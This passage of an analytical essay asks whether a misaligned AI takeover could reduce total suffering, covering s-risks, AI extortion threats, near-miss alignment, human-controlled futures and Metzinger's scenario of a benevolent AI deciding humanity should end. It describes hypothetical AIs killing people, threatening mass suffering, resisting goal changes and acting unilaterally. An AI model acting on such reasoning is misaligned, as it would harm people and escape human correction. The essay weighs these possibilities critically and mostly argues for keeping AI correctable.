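This would produce an s-risk only if the AI needed very large numbers of flexible workers, pain-like states were an efficient way to control them, and the workers really felt those states. The evolution of pain is weak evidence that it is efficient, because evolution also produced flapping wings and engineers found another way to fly.

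Tomasik himself doubts that an AI would need so many flexible workers. Once it had built its paperclip factories, most of the work could be fixed and mechanical, with few accidents and no hunger or predators. A few intelligent supervisors might be enough. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that a superintelligence might do best without consciousness. In people, consciousness is associated with new tasks that demand attention, and a system that had mastered everything could work with as little conscious attention as an experienced driver on a familiar road.

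These doubts are strongest for an AI that makes simple objects such as paperclips, which need no further thought once made. An AI whose goal was to prove as many theorems as possible might keep more minds at work, because it would never run out of new problems. Gloor adds that several competing AIs might create more sentient processes than a single AI without rivals, because each would have to predict the others and react quickly to them. The number of suffering workers therefore depends on the AI's goal and its rivals, and nobody can know either in advance.

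### Detailed simulations

An AI might also create minds to study them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime" when the minds are conscious and the AI mistreats them. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to learn about human psychology, and then deletes them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, perhaps to estimate how often intelligent species arise and whether it should expect to meet any. If the simulated animals could feel, the simulation would repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering, possibly many times.

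The AI would do this only if it wanted the information and had no easier way to get it. Its interest in human psychology might be greatest before the takeover, when it had to predict how people would resist, and fade once they were dead. An interest in other civilisations could last much longer, because a rival from another star might be the main remaining threat to its plans.

Whether there is a way that uses fewer resources is partly a question about computing. Tomasik mentions Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which suggests that the only way to find out what some complex systems will do is to run them step by step. But a computer would probably have to be at least as large as a planet to simulate every particle of it, so even an AI with billions of planets at its disposal could simulate only billions of worlds in full detail.

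The AI would have to simplify its simulations, perhaps by representing oceans and rocks roughly and saving the detail for living things. Each simulation would then need less computation but contain nearly as much suffering, because the brains of the simulated animals are among the parts most likely to remain detailed. Other shortcuts would prevent more suffering. If climate and geography largely determine how a civilisation turns out, the AI could leave individual animals out of the model. It could also study the origin of life in a laboratory, using only chemicals, which are not sentient.

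### Threats and conflict

Workers and simulations would suffer as a by-product of other aims, but an AI might also create suffering on purpose. If two powerful AIs want the same resources and only one cares about suffering, the indifferent one can threaten to create a trillion minds in agony unless its rival gives way. If the rival refuses, the indifferent AI might carry out the threat to make its next one more credible.

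Extortion requires a target, so an AI that had defeated everyone on Earth and met nobody in space would gain nothing from it. The danger would be greater while several AIs were still competing for control, or if a victorious AI later met another civilisation. The target must also care about suffering and be willing to give in to threats. If it had a firm policy of never giving in, and its rivals knew this, they would have little reason to threaten it.

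Extortion could produce worse suffering than the other mechanisms, since its purpose is to create whatever the target most wants to prevent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide also considers AIs with vengeful motives, which might arise under selection pressures like those that made people vengeful.

Scholars disagree about how often powerful civilisations would come into conflict. Torres has argued that settling space would have terrible consequences. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply, calls Torres's picture Hobbesian and "largely flawed and unpersuasive", though it agrees that any discussion of humanity's future in space should include s-risks. The exchange concerns settlement by humans, and AIs might be better or worse than people at making binding agreements.

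### Whether digital minds can suffer

If no computer can feel anything, an AI could fill the galaxy with robots and simulations without adding any suffering. Some philosophers think that having a mind depends on how a system processes information, so a computer that processed information as a suffering brain does would suffer too. Others think that feeling depends on something in living bodies that a program can only imitate.

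Gloor wrote in 2021 that most philosophers of mind consider digital sentience possible, and concluded that a probability below about 5 per cent would be hard to justify. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says only that digital minds might be able to suffer according to some theories of consciousness. Both claims are about what is possible in principle. Someone can accept that a perfect digital copy of a human brain would feel pain and still doubt that a factory robot would.

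It therefore matters how complex a system must be before it can suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed that suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, roughly a representation of oneself as the one to whom things happen. If so, most of an AI's processes might feel nothing. Sotala and Gloor point out that if much simpler algorithms can suffer, an AI that took no care to avoid suffering would be more likely to create a great deal of it by accident. Tomasik prefers a broad definition of consciousness and calls it chauvinistic to deny that an agent with far more general intelligence than a human is conscious in a way that matters morally.

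Intelligence is a doubtful guide to whether something can suffer, however. People think hens suffer because hens have nervous systems similar to those of humans and behave as if they were in pain, not because hens are intelligent. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of pain. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines, which share no ancestry with animals. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence either way, because it has learned from human writing how people describe theirs. There is still no agreed test for suffering in a machine.

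Gloor adds that even if computers cannot be conscious, an AI might use materials that can be made conscious. It would do so only if it found those materials useful. If only living tissue can feel, an AI that preferred silicon and steel might leave a world with almost nothing in it that can suffer. This is the best case for someone who wants a takeover to end suffering.

### A break-even calculation

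The possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it can change whether a takeover reduces expected suffering, which is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability. Suppose a takeover would prevent all the suffering that would otherwise occur on Earth, counted as 1 unit, but has a probability *p* of creating 1,000 units elsewhere. It would then change expected suffering by 1,000*p* − 1. These numbers are invented, though 1,000 is far below the estimates of what one star could support.

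| Chance of creating 1,000 units | Expected suffering created | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | +9 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | +99 |

A takeover increases expected suffering once *p* exceeds 1 in 1,000. One can estimate *p* by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI expands into space, a 10 per cent chance that it then runs huge numbers of complex minds in bad conditions, and a 5 per cent chance that such minds can suffer. Then *p* is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400, and expected suffering rises by 1.5 units. Someone who agrees with Schneider might put the second probability at 1 per cent. In that case *p* is 1 in 4,000, and expected suffering falls by 0.75 units.

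In both cases, the takeover would most likely reduce suffering, with a probability of 399 in 400 even when *p* is 1 in 400. The worst s-risks are likewise much less likely than human extinction, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide. A person can therefore believe that a takeover would probably reduce suffering and still think it a terrible gamble.

Tomasik tried to break the harm down by source. In what he calls "made-up estimates", he gave a typical rogue AI −20 for suffering workers and other subprocesses, −80 for experiments and simulations, −10 for strange behaviour that humans would avoid, and −100 for the possibility that it finds a way to make the universe larger or longer-lasting. The total is −210, and nearly half of it comes from the last item, which may be physically impossible. If the AI wanted to shrink the universe instead, he would replace the −100 with something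 like +50. He warns that the analysis has "huge error bars".

### Tiny probabilities

Many people distrust calculations in which a remote possibility outweighs everything else. Beckers, in *AAAI*, discusses the idea that the possibility of an AI causing extreme human suffering, however unlikely, deserves serious consideration, and the parallel idea about humans causing extreme suffering to an AI. He considers the philosophy behind both ideas problematic.

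A one-in-a-billion chance that a takeover would cause a trillion units of suffering has an expected value of 1,000 units of suffering. With high enough stakes, a scenario that almost nobody believes could therefore outweigh all the suffering on Earth. But one could also invent a similarly unlikely scenario in which the takeover prevents a trillion units. The result would then depend on which of two tiny probabilities was larger, which nobody can determine.

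It may be reasonable to ignore chances that small, but a chance of 1 in 400 is much harder to ignore, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. Given the figures above, anyone who accepts the outcome premise must be confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, even though nobody knows the system's goals. Uncertainty about machine consciousness does not justify that confidence, because it is a reason to give both possibilities some weight.

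A different objection is that the calculation leaves out happiness. Gloor expects futures under indifferent AIs to contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering, because so much would be going on in them. If 1,000 units of suffering came with 2,000 of happiness, a traditional utilitarian might welcome the takeover. But they would welcome it because it filled the universe, which is close to the opposite of what a pro-extinctionist wants.

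### Human survivors

The calculation also assumes that a takeover would end suffering on Earth, which it might not if the AI left some people alive. If there were only a 50 per cent chance of removing the 1 unit, the expected benefit would be halved, and the takeover would be expected to do more harm than good if *p* exceeded 1 in 2,000.

Survivors might live well if the AI gave even slight weight to their welfare, since a superintelligence could feed and nurse a small population using few of its resources. They might also live very badly, because an AI whose goal required living humans, but not contented ones, could keep them as people keep caged hens. Sotala and Gloor argue that civilisations, like individuals, can suffer fates worse than death. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube, as worse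 than dying. Those patients were judging illness under human care, and captivity under an indifferent AI could be much worse.

For someone who wants humanity to end, human survival under AI rule would combine the harms of extinction with those of continued human existence. Many people would presumably have died in the takeover, others would still be having children, and no human could change this. The suffering of a few million captives would be small by astronomical standards, unless the AI bred or copied them in much larger numbers.

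### Suffering elsewhere in the universe

If animals suffer on other planets, only a civilisation that cared about them and could reach them could help. Pearce has argued that humans or their descendants might one day do so. A misaligned takeover would probably destroy that chance. Gloor nevertheless thinks that people who want to reduce suffering have more to lose than to gain from space settlement, because the observable universe appears to be empty and a rescue would require a civilisation firmly guided by compassion. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) also thinks that settling space would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values guided the settlers.

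An indifferent AI might even end some distant suffering by accident, if it mined an inhabited planet and killed the animals there. A strict negative utilitarian would have to count this in the AI's favour. Gloor mentions a more hopeful possibility, in which a superintelligence with good values bargains with AIs in other parts of the universe and persuades them to cause less suffering. A misaligned AI would have no reason to bargain for this unless suffering interfered with its goal.

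A takeover could also be less harmful than the calculation suggests if it kept out alien civilisations. If aliens would eventually have settled the same region and created 600 units of suffering there, an AI that created 1,000 would add only 400, and the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 400. An AI that expanded without creating any minds could keep the aliens out and prevent all 600. But Knutsson notes that human settlers might cause less suffering than aliens would, in which case humanity's survival could be an advantage. If the universe is as empty as it looks, there may be no aliens to displace or distant animals to rescue.

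Humanity is a more likely rival for the same space. The calculation has so far assumed that without a takeover, people stay on Earth and things go on much as they do now, which Gloor considers improbable over very long periods. Suppose instead that humans who survive have a probability *r* of spreading through space and creating 1,000 units of suffering. Expected suffering is then 1,000*p* with a takeover and 1 + 1,000*r* without one, so a takeover increases it only if *p* exceeds *r* by more than 1 in 1,000. If both are 10 per cent, a takeover reduces expected suffering by 1 unit.

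## Whether a future under human control would contain less suffering

If people who keep control of AI are likely to fill space with more suffering than a misaligned AI would, someone who cares only about suffering has a reason to prefer the takeover. This argument doesn't require the AI to do any good.

### Why people might create more suffering than an AI

People value minds, and most visions of a good future in space are full of people, animals or digital beings. A civilisation able to create such beings would probably create a great many. An AI that wants paperclips has no interest in minds except as workers or sources of information. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor points out that an AI with a random goal and an AI with human values could both be indifferent to kinds of suffering that people overlook, but he thinks the one with human values is more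 likely to cause them. People might simulate whole wildernesses for their beauty, including the animals that starve there, or play virtual reality games whose characters can feel pain.

If human settlers and their descendants numbered 10<sup>18</sup> and one in a thousand were miserable, there would be 10<sup>15</sup> miserable people. An indifferent AI that ran its factories with 10<sup>12</sup> supervisors, all just as miserable, would cause a thousandth as much suffering. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mostly happy future could contain more suffering than one in which everyone is miserable.

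Human history gives some support to this pessimism. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that the human future will contain atrocities by default, because almost every past society committed them, often without recognising them as such. The essay adds that it would be suspicious if atrocities had been everywhere throughout history and then ended thirty years ago. Greater wealth doesn't reliably prevent them, since the richest societies in history run the largest factory farms.

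Gloor lists competition, indifference, war, hatred of other groups and sadism among the past causes of large-scale suffering. A misaligned AI would probably be indifferent too and might fight wars with rivals, but it would be less likely to hate anyone or enjoy cruelty. An AI with human values would also be an easier target for threats to cause suffering.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the AI would create few minds. As Sotala and Gloor argue, an indifferent AI might create suffering workers and simulations whenever they were useful to it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many minds either the AI or humans would create.

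### AI aligned with flawed values

People could keep control of AI by giving it instructions that they can later change. Or they could build an AI that shares their values and let it act without supervision. If those values are flawed, the second approach is more dangerous, because nobody could correct the AI afterwards.

A forum post by jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, summarises a paper in which they sort the ways AI could cause suffering into three categories:

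1. Human misuse of AI. Governments might use it for surveillance and repression, companies to run factory farms more efficiently or sell addictive products, and small groups to make biological weapons.
2. Uncontrolled misaligned AI. Such an AI might exploit people as resources, hurt them to make them comply, or kill them because they are in its way.
3. Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Such an AI might expand factory farming, spread wild animal suffering, reproduce human lives that contain severe chronic suffering, or pursue some measure of success that leaves suffering out.

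They think that discussions of AI safety have overlooked the third category in particular. Aligning AI with society's present values, they write, "would not amount to genuine moral alignment", and could make today's moral blind spots permanent. For example, an AI told to raise economic output would count a dozen eggs as a gain and ignore the hen's pain.

Some of these blind spots already appear in official documents. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart reports that the intergovernmental AI governance frameworks he and Ronen Bar examined systemically exclude animals' interests. The few that mention animals usually treat them as resources or as parts of an ecosystem. People neglect human suffering too. Leighton's *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* cites the denial of morphine to dying patients.

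One proposal for making alignment fairer is to have AI reflect the full range of human values. *Position* (2026), a paper for a machine learning workshop in Seoul, objects that evolution and culture shaped those values for short-term survival and loyalty to the tribe, so they are poorly suited to a large society with powerful technology. Including more people's values would not help animals such as hens if nearly everyone consulted was content to ignore them.

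This is good evidence that alignment with present values could preserve a great deal of suffering, but weaker evidence that a misaligned AI would cause less. Neither an AI with flawed human values nor one that cares only about paperclips would care about a hen's pain, but the first would want eggs because people do. However, people might accept a substitute that was cheaper and tasted the same, while an AI trained to run an egg business might not.

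The Center on Long-Term Risk says that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. It is not sufficient because people could use an obedient AI to do harm, perhaps by taking wildlife to other planets without considering the animals' welfare. It is not necessary because developers might prevent an AI's worst behaviour without making it share their goals. Neither point is a reason to want AI out of human control. jonleighton and david-veldran call for responsible human control, and *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* asks for institutions and policies that give suffering more attention.

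### Near misses

A different danger comes from trying to give an AI good values and almost succeeding. Gloor gives the example of an AI that is meant to make as many happy minds as possible but has a slightly wrong understanding of happiness. If it has learned to recognise happy minds by what they say about themselves, it might design minds that always report being happy, although many of them are anxious or in pain. Since its goal is to make as many as possible, it would repeat the mistake wherever it found enough matter and energy. A paperclip maximiser with the same resources would probably create fewer suffering minds, because it would make mostly paperclips.

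Tomasik describes a similar case on his website, Reducing Suffering, in which an AI fills the reachable universe with slightly abnormal minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. He thinks this universe would contain far less suffering than one produced by another near miss, in which the AI understands human values perfectly but an error reverses its goal. An AI asked to maximise some quantity V would then maximise −V and produce whatever people considered worst, and it would do more harm the better it understood their values.

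Tomasik hopes that this second case is unrealistic. He imagines a cosmic ray causing the error, which suitable computer memory could correct. He worries slightly more about human mistakes, such as a missing minus sign, though independent teams could check for those. People do sometimes reverse an instruction by accident. In 2016, hackers sent a fraudulent email to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. When an aide asked the campaign's computer staff about it, one of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "legitimate". He later said he had meant to write "illegitimate". Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

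If someone tries to make an AI minimise suffering, even a small chance that the goal will be reversed, so that the AI maximises suffering, could matter a great deal. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Giving the AI concern for suffering could at best remove that millionth, whereas a reversal would produce the maximum. The attempt would therefore increase expected suffering if the probability of reversal was above one in a million. Someone who wants more happiness has much less to fear from a reversal of that goal alone, because an AI that minimised happiness could remove only the little that the future would contain by default.

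Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and draws no firm conclusion from it. The calculation assumes that careful checking would not change the probability of a reversal, and the figure of one in a million is only an illustration. The argument is also about whether to write concern for suffering into an AI's goal. An AI could follow human instructions and leave people alive without having such a goal for an error to reverse.

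Concern for more kinds of beings can make a near miss worse. Tomasik notes that a human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's about 3 billion, so a computer might simulate roughly 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Many animal advocates think a cow counts for more than a twenty-eighth of a human. By their standards, an AI that tried to create happy cows and failed would cause more suffering than one that made the same mistake with people.

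Gloor expects most near misses in specifying human values to produce about as much suffering as a typical misaligned AI. Tomasik gives two reasons why some might produce less. An AI that mostly understood human values might know to avoid the worst agonies, such as animals being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them if they were useful. An AI that misunderstood sentience might also create far fewer sentient beings than people would have wanted. His main worry is that reversals and similar errors could be bad enough to outweigh these reductions in suffering, even if they are very unlikely.

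### Control by cruel or fanatical people

An AI that did exactly what its controllers wanted could still cause terrible suffering if they wanted it to. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on people who score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao had such personalities. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed, and according to Albert Speer he watched the film again and again.

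Past dictators eventually died or lost power. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has an obedient AI as capable as any human and can live indefinitely by copying his mind into a computer. He could rule forever, with nobody left to restrain him. This could be worse than rule by an indifferent AI, which would have no reason to cause more suffering than its work required.

Althaus and Baumann suspect that people with malevolent traits are overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, since many of them crave power and some of the traits may help them gain it. The most dangerous may be hard to identify, because they control their impulses and can pretend to be selfless. But Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability and ideology may explain more than personality.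 They also say the evidence is fairly weak that malevolent leaders increase broader dangers, such as war between great powers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* rates work on the problem "sometimes recommended" and finds fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

A ruler could also cause extreme suffering out of conviction. Tomasik mentions the belief, which many Christians and Muslims have held, that eternal torment is a just punishment for people of the wrong religion. A ruler who believed this might think it right to inflict such a punishment himself. Cruel people might not need to rule to cause extreme suffering. Gloor imagines a future in which everyone, including a few sadists, receives an enormous share of the universe's resources to use as they please.

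These risks of human control are serious, but they give only limited support to the case for a misaligned takeover. Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent people would also make misaligned AI more likely, because they take more risks and would ignore warning signs more readily. An AI might also learn from them to make threats and refuse compromise. Keeping such people away from power would therefore reduce both the risks of human control and the risk of misaligned AI.

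Tomasik also thinks future people's values are less likely to go disastrously wrong than a nearly aligned AI's. Human brains are similar, and it is hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as physically possible. An AI that had failed to learn human values properly would lack the instincts that people share.

### Whether alignment work reduces suffering

Gloor judges work on AI alignment "(probably) positive" for people whose main concern is preventing bad outcomes, but with high variance. The benefit is that a compassionate AI would be willing to make small sacrifices. For example, it might run fewer or less detailed simulations, and build slightly less efficient robots that were happy most of the time. The variance is high mainly because alignment work raises the chance of a near miss, an AI with nearly human values, as well as the chance of an AI with the right values.

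Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take particular care to avoid them. He bases this on his judgement of many uncertain effects rather than on a calculation. Someone who thought reversals were much more likely than he does could reasonably disagree.

Tomasik describes the risk of near misses as a curve that rises and then falls as alignment research improves. The risk is close to zero with no research, because nobody has tried to give AI human values, and zero with perfect research, because the AI has exactly the right values. Nobody knows whether humanity has passed the peak, so more research could increase or reduce the risk. However, the curve covers only near misses, and most suffering may come from other causes. Avoiding alignment research altogether would also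 be hard, since companies that sell AI will keep trying to make it do what they and their customers want.

The risk of near misses is a reason to avoid particular mistakes in AI design. Gloor thinks early AI designs should not try to specify human values in full, and he favours systems that people can still correct. An AI that helped keep the world stable while people thought further would offer many of the benefits of control without trying to fill the universe with happy minds. Someone who fears near misses can support all of this without wanting an indifferent AI to take over.

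A civilisation that cares about suffering can also correct its mistakes. If people learned that the characters in their games were in pain, some would campaign to change the games, and they might eventually succeed. An indifferent AI could make the same discovery and have no reason to change anything. It would also resist changes to its goals, so its first mistake about suffering could be permanent.

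Some people conclude from this that suffering-focused altruists should ensure humanity survives and leave the difficult moral questions to wiser descendants. Gloor thinks this puts too much trust in the descendants. If careful and compassionate people control the future, most of the danger has already passed. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events become irreversible before such people are in charge. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that if humans settled distant stars before reflecting together on their values, the settlements might be too far apart to coordinate.

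Gloor directs this criticism mainly at efforts to prevent extinction from causes other than AI, which he considers unpromising and possibly harmful from a suffering-focused standpoint. It is a weaker objection to keeping control of AI, because a misaligned takeover would itself be irreversible, and the criticism gives people another reason to avoid one. But it also shows that the ability to correct mistakes does little good unless enough people use it before an AI or a ruler makes the present arrangements permanent.

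### Ranking four futures

Someone who wants as little suffering as possible can compare four possible futures in pairs. In the first, humans die out and leave no AI or other intelligent successor, but wild animals survive. In the second, a misaligned AI takes over. In the third, people keep control but have much the same moral blind spots as today. In the fourth, the people in control care about all sentient beings.

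| Comparison | Which probably has less suffering | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction without a successor and misaligned takeover | Extinction | Gloor argues for this because the AI might expand into space |
| Concerned control and misaligned takeover | Concerned control | Gloor argues for this because compassion would limit harmful simulations and workers |
| Concerned control and flawed control | Concerned control | This follows almost by definition, apart from the danger of near misses |
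| Extinction without a successor and flawed control | Extinction | Gloor argues for this tentatively, because people might settle space |
| Extinction without a successor and concerned control | Unclear | A guess about wild animals and the risks of expansion |
| Flawed control and misaligned takeover | Unclear | A guess about how many minds each would create and how it would treat them |

Strict negative utilitarians would probably rank extinction first if they expect even a compassionate civilisation to make some serious mistakes in space. They could rank human control first if such a civilisation ended the suffering of wild animals on Earth and expanded very cautiously or not at all. Gloor notes that someone with a strongly suffering-focused view may prefer a small paradise on Earth to one that spans many galaxies, because expanding from one to the other carries risks.

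For anyone thinking of welcoming an AI takeover, the most important comparison is between flawed human control and takeover by a misaligned AI. It is also the hardest to settle. People may create more minds than the AI would, and some people may be deliberately cruel. But people may also treat most of those minds better than the AI would, and change their behaviour when they learn that they have caused suffering.

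Someone who also values happiness will rank the futures differently. The table below uses invented amounts of happiness and suffering. It assumes, in the AI's favour, that flawed human control would produce twice as much suffering as the AI. Each score is happiness minus suffering, with suffering given 1, 30 or 60 times the weight of happiness.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Suffering × 1 | Suffering × 30 | Suffering × 60 |
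|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without a successor | 1 | 1 | 0 | −29 | −59 |
| Misaligned takeover | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2,900 | −5,900 |
| Flawed control | 5,000 | 200 | 4,800 | −1,000 | −7,000 |
| Concerned control | 10,000 | 2 | 9,998 | 9,940 | 9,880 |

A traditional utilitarian, who gives suffering and happiness equal weight, ranks concerned control first and flawed control second. If suffering counts 30 times as much as happiness, extinction ranks above flawed control, but flawed control still ranks above the takeover. The takeover ranks above flawed control only when suffering counts at least 49 times as much, and extinction ranks above concerned control only when the weight reaches almost 10,000. By Gloor's own rough test, a view makes preventing bad outcomes its practical priority if it counts extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as much as the best happiness.

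The takeover never ranks first in this example, but people may not be able to choose any of the other three futures directly. If they prevent a takeover and survive, they could end up with either flawed or concerned control. On the figures above, a strict negative utilitarian should prefer human control if the chance of concerned control is more than about 51 per cent. If flawed control would produce only 10 per cent more suffering than the AI, the chance need only be just over 9 per cent. If flawed control would produce less suffering than the AI, human control is better whatever the chance of concerned control.

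Gloor is not optimistic about that chance. He estimates that a future with nearly as much happiness as possible is about 40 times less likely than the many futures in which settling space leads to much less happiness. But his estimate also covers futures under AI control, and people could show real concern for all sentient beings and still fall far short of maximum happiness. They can also make such concern more common while they still have control, for instance by persuading others that hens matter.

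## An aligned AI that concludes humanity should end

Even an AI that shared human values, rather than pursuing a goal that nobody intended, might decide that humanity should end. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, draws on all of human science, and surpasses people in moral reasoning as well as factual knowledge. It fully respects people's interests and the values they gave it, and helps them with political advice and social planning. After studying people closely, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and it "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger does not say what the AI does next.

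The AI's conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The AI is a moral authority, and its creators know that it reasons about ethics far better than they do.
2. Lives contain more suffering than the beings who live them notice. Evolution has built self-deception into their nervous systems, and they almost never reach even a neutral balance of good and bad experience.
3. Suffering is not the mirror image of joy. It involves an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, so preventing it is a higher value than creating happiness.
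4. No being can suffer from its own non-existence.
5. People cannot see that non-existence would be better for future beings, because an "existence bias" makes them do almost anything to go on living.

Metzinger claims only that a machine could conceivably arrive at antinatalism for purely ethical reasons. He stresses that the scenario "is not a prediction", assigns it no probability, and offers it as a tool to keep the public debate about AI from becoming shallow. In a German newspaper version, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), he adds that the scenario might explain why nobody has found signs of other civilisations if advanced ones are common (the Fermi paradox). On this explanation, they presumably built compassionate machines and then died out.

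He also describes an alternative, Scenario 2. Meditation, new drugs or brain technology might make human lives worth living, and the AI could help people redesign their brains to achieve this. Wild animals would remain a problem even if every human became a "vegan Buddha". Still, an AI that could improve human lives this much would have much less reason to recommend that people die out, so its argument also depends on the alternatives premise.

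### Testing the premises

Metzinger defines the AI as a moral authority but denies that there are moral facts for it to discover. In his view, it is an authority only because it works out what is in people's best interest and how to make their conflicting moral intuitions consistent. Its conclusion therefore depends on what people value, and defining the AI as an authority does not make that conclusion right. Someone who still valued survival above comfort after careful thought would not have overlooked any moral fact.

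The people in the story also know that the AI reasons well, whereas real people would have to judge this partly by its conclusions. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure that the AI's moral training worked, and gives antinatalism a 1 per cent chance of being right, in whatever sense an ethical view can be right. Suppose also that a well-trained AI would recommend antinatalism if and only if the view were right, while a badly trained one would have a 20 per cent chance of recommending it regardless. If the AI recommends it, her probability that the training worked falls to 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.01), or about 49 per cent.

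Her confidence in antinatalism should also rise, from 1 per cent to about 49 per cent, so she would have to take the AI very seriously. But even odds are a poor basis for ending the species, which nobody could undo. The AI would be most convincing to people who already half agreed with it. Someone who had given antinatalism a 50 per cent chance from the start, for example, would remain about 98 per cent sure that the training had worked.

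People plausibly overlook some of their suffering, and Benatar argues much the same. The claim that almost no life reaches even a neutral balance is far bolder, and Metzinger himself allows that his premise about hidden suffering might be false. To know that this bolder claim was true, the AI would need a way to weigh suffering against joy, and Metzinger leaves the measure open. Even if it perfectly recorded every hour of pain and pleasure in a person's life, it would still have to decide how many hours of delight make up for an hour of toothache. It could ask the person or watch what she chose, but then it would be relying on the judgement that Metzinger thinks evolution has distorted.

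Most people would agree that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier. The AI goes much further when it makes minimising suffering its main aim. A doctor can treat a broken leg before doing a routine check-up without thinking it would be best to have no patients. Metzinger asks whether the AI would give suffering absolute or only relative priority. With relative priority, as in weighted negative utilitarianism, a happy enough life could still be worth starting. But if almost every life really has a negative balance, the AI needn't give suffering priority to want fewer such lives, since a traditional utilitarian would want the same.

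It is hard to deny that nobody suffers from not existing, but it does not follow that non-existence is in anybody's interest. As Harman objected to Benatar, beings who never exist have no interests. The AI could argue instead that creating them would be bad for them, but that argument would not apply to people who are already alive and want to stay alive. Metzinger says antinatalists generally would not violate the rights of existing beings by demanding that anyone kill them.

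### Existence bias

Metzinger calls existence bias the deepest human cognitive bias. When people are uncertain, he argues, they nearly always try to preserve their own existence, even when this is irrational, because evolution has built the goal into their nervous systems. He compares it to what the Buddha called *bhava-tanhā*, the craving for existence. He also cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that people predict their own future existence and then act to make the prediction come true, which would make them want to live whether or not their lives were good.

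Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, because it undermines a belief by showing that its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. A man who learns that he trusts a stranger only because of a drug should look for other evidence that the stranger is honest. Similarly, if people would cling to life however bad it was, nearly everyone's desire to live is weak evidence that their lives go well. Optimists would need better evidence, such as how people feel from hour to hour.

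People who discount their wish to live because it evolved have not learned that their lives are bad. Evolution also explains why pain feels so urgent, since animals that ignored their injuries tended to die. If its evolutionary origin discredits the wish to live, it may equally discredit the sense that suffering matters more than joy. Metzinger could fairly reply that people feel the badness of pain directly, while the wish to live is only an attitude to the future, but people feel joy directly too.

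The word "bias" also suggests that there is a correct answer. An estimate of a building's height can be biased because the building has a true height, but a wish to live is not an estimate. Since Metzinger rejects moral facts, he cannot say that people who wish to live are mistaken about the true value of life, only that the wish sometimes conflicts with their other values. A woman who decided long ago to refuse treatment at the end of a painful illness may panic and beg for it when the time comes. Her panic looks like a bias because she would reject it when calm. But if she knew everything the AI knew about her life, thought it over calmly and still wanted to live, calling her wish a bias would only restate that the AI cares more about suffering than she does.

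Existence bias concerns a person's own survival, so it does not fully explain why people want humanity to continue after they die. Some people who fear death want no children, and others would die to save theirs. If Handfield is right that people's projects lose much of their point when nobody comes after them, people have a reason to want humanity to continue that has little to do with fear of death.

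### How the AI learned ethics

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor is sympathetic to much of Metzinger's argument. He thinks the concept of existence bias has considerable merit, and that there are many reasons to prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. But he thinks that considering only how experiences feel leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

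His main objection is that the story leaves out how the AI learned ethics. He strongly suspects there is no single correct way to teach ethics to an AI. The creators would have to decide what they meant by "ethics" or "altruism", and people mean different things by these words. If the AI learned from examples instead, somebody would have to choose and label them.

The creators would also have to decide how the AI should work out what people value. If it used revealed preferences, which are what people choose in practice, it would see people avoiding death and conclude that they valued life, so it could never discover an existence bias. If it used extrapolated preferences, which are roughly what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it could discover the bias. But there are many ways to make a person's conflicting wishes consistent. One AI might keep her dread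 of pain and drop her love of life, and another might do the reverse.

Gloor concludes that an AI could reach a view nearly everybody rejects only if its creators had set it up in a way that allowed this. He thinks people might accept the view if the AI could eventually convince them, by argument alone, that it matched what they cared about on reflection. Otherwise, they could reasonably regard it as one interpretation of what they "should" value, based on "unilateral judgment calls made by the AI's creators".

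This undermines the AI's authority, though it does not show that its conclusion is wrong. Creators who told an AI to question every human assumption might have chosen well, since past societies were often sure of things that now seem appalling. Gloor accepts this and wants moral inquiry to be open to discovering blind spots, but he doesn't want it to arrive at "progress" that no longer has anything to do with human goals. He sees the choice as between letting the AI treat the preference for existence as a possible bias and ruling this out in advance.

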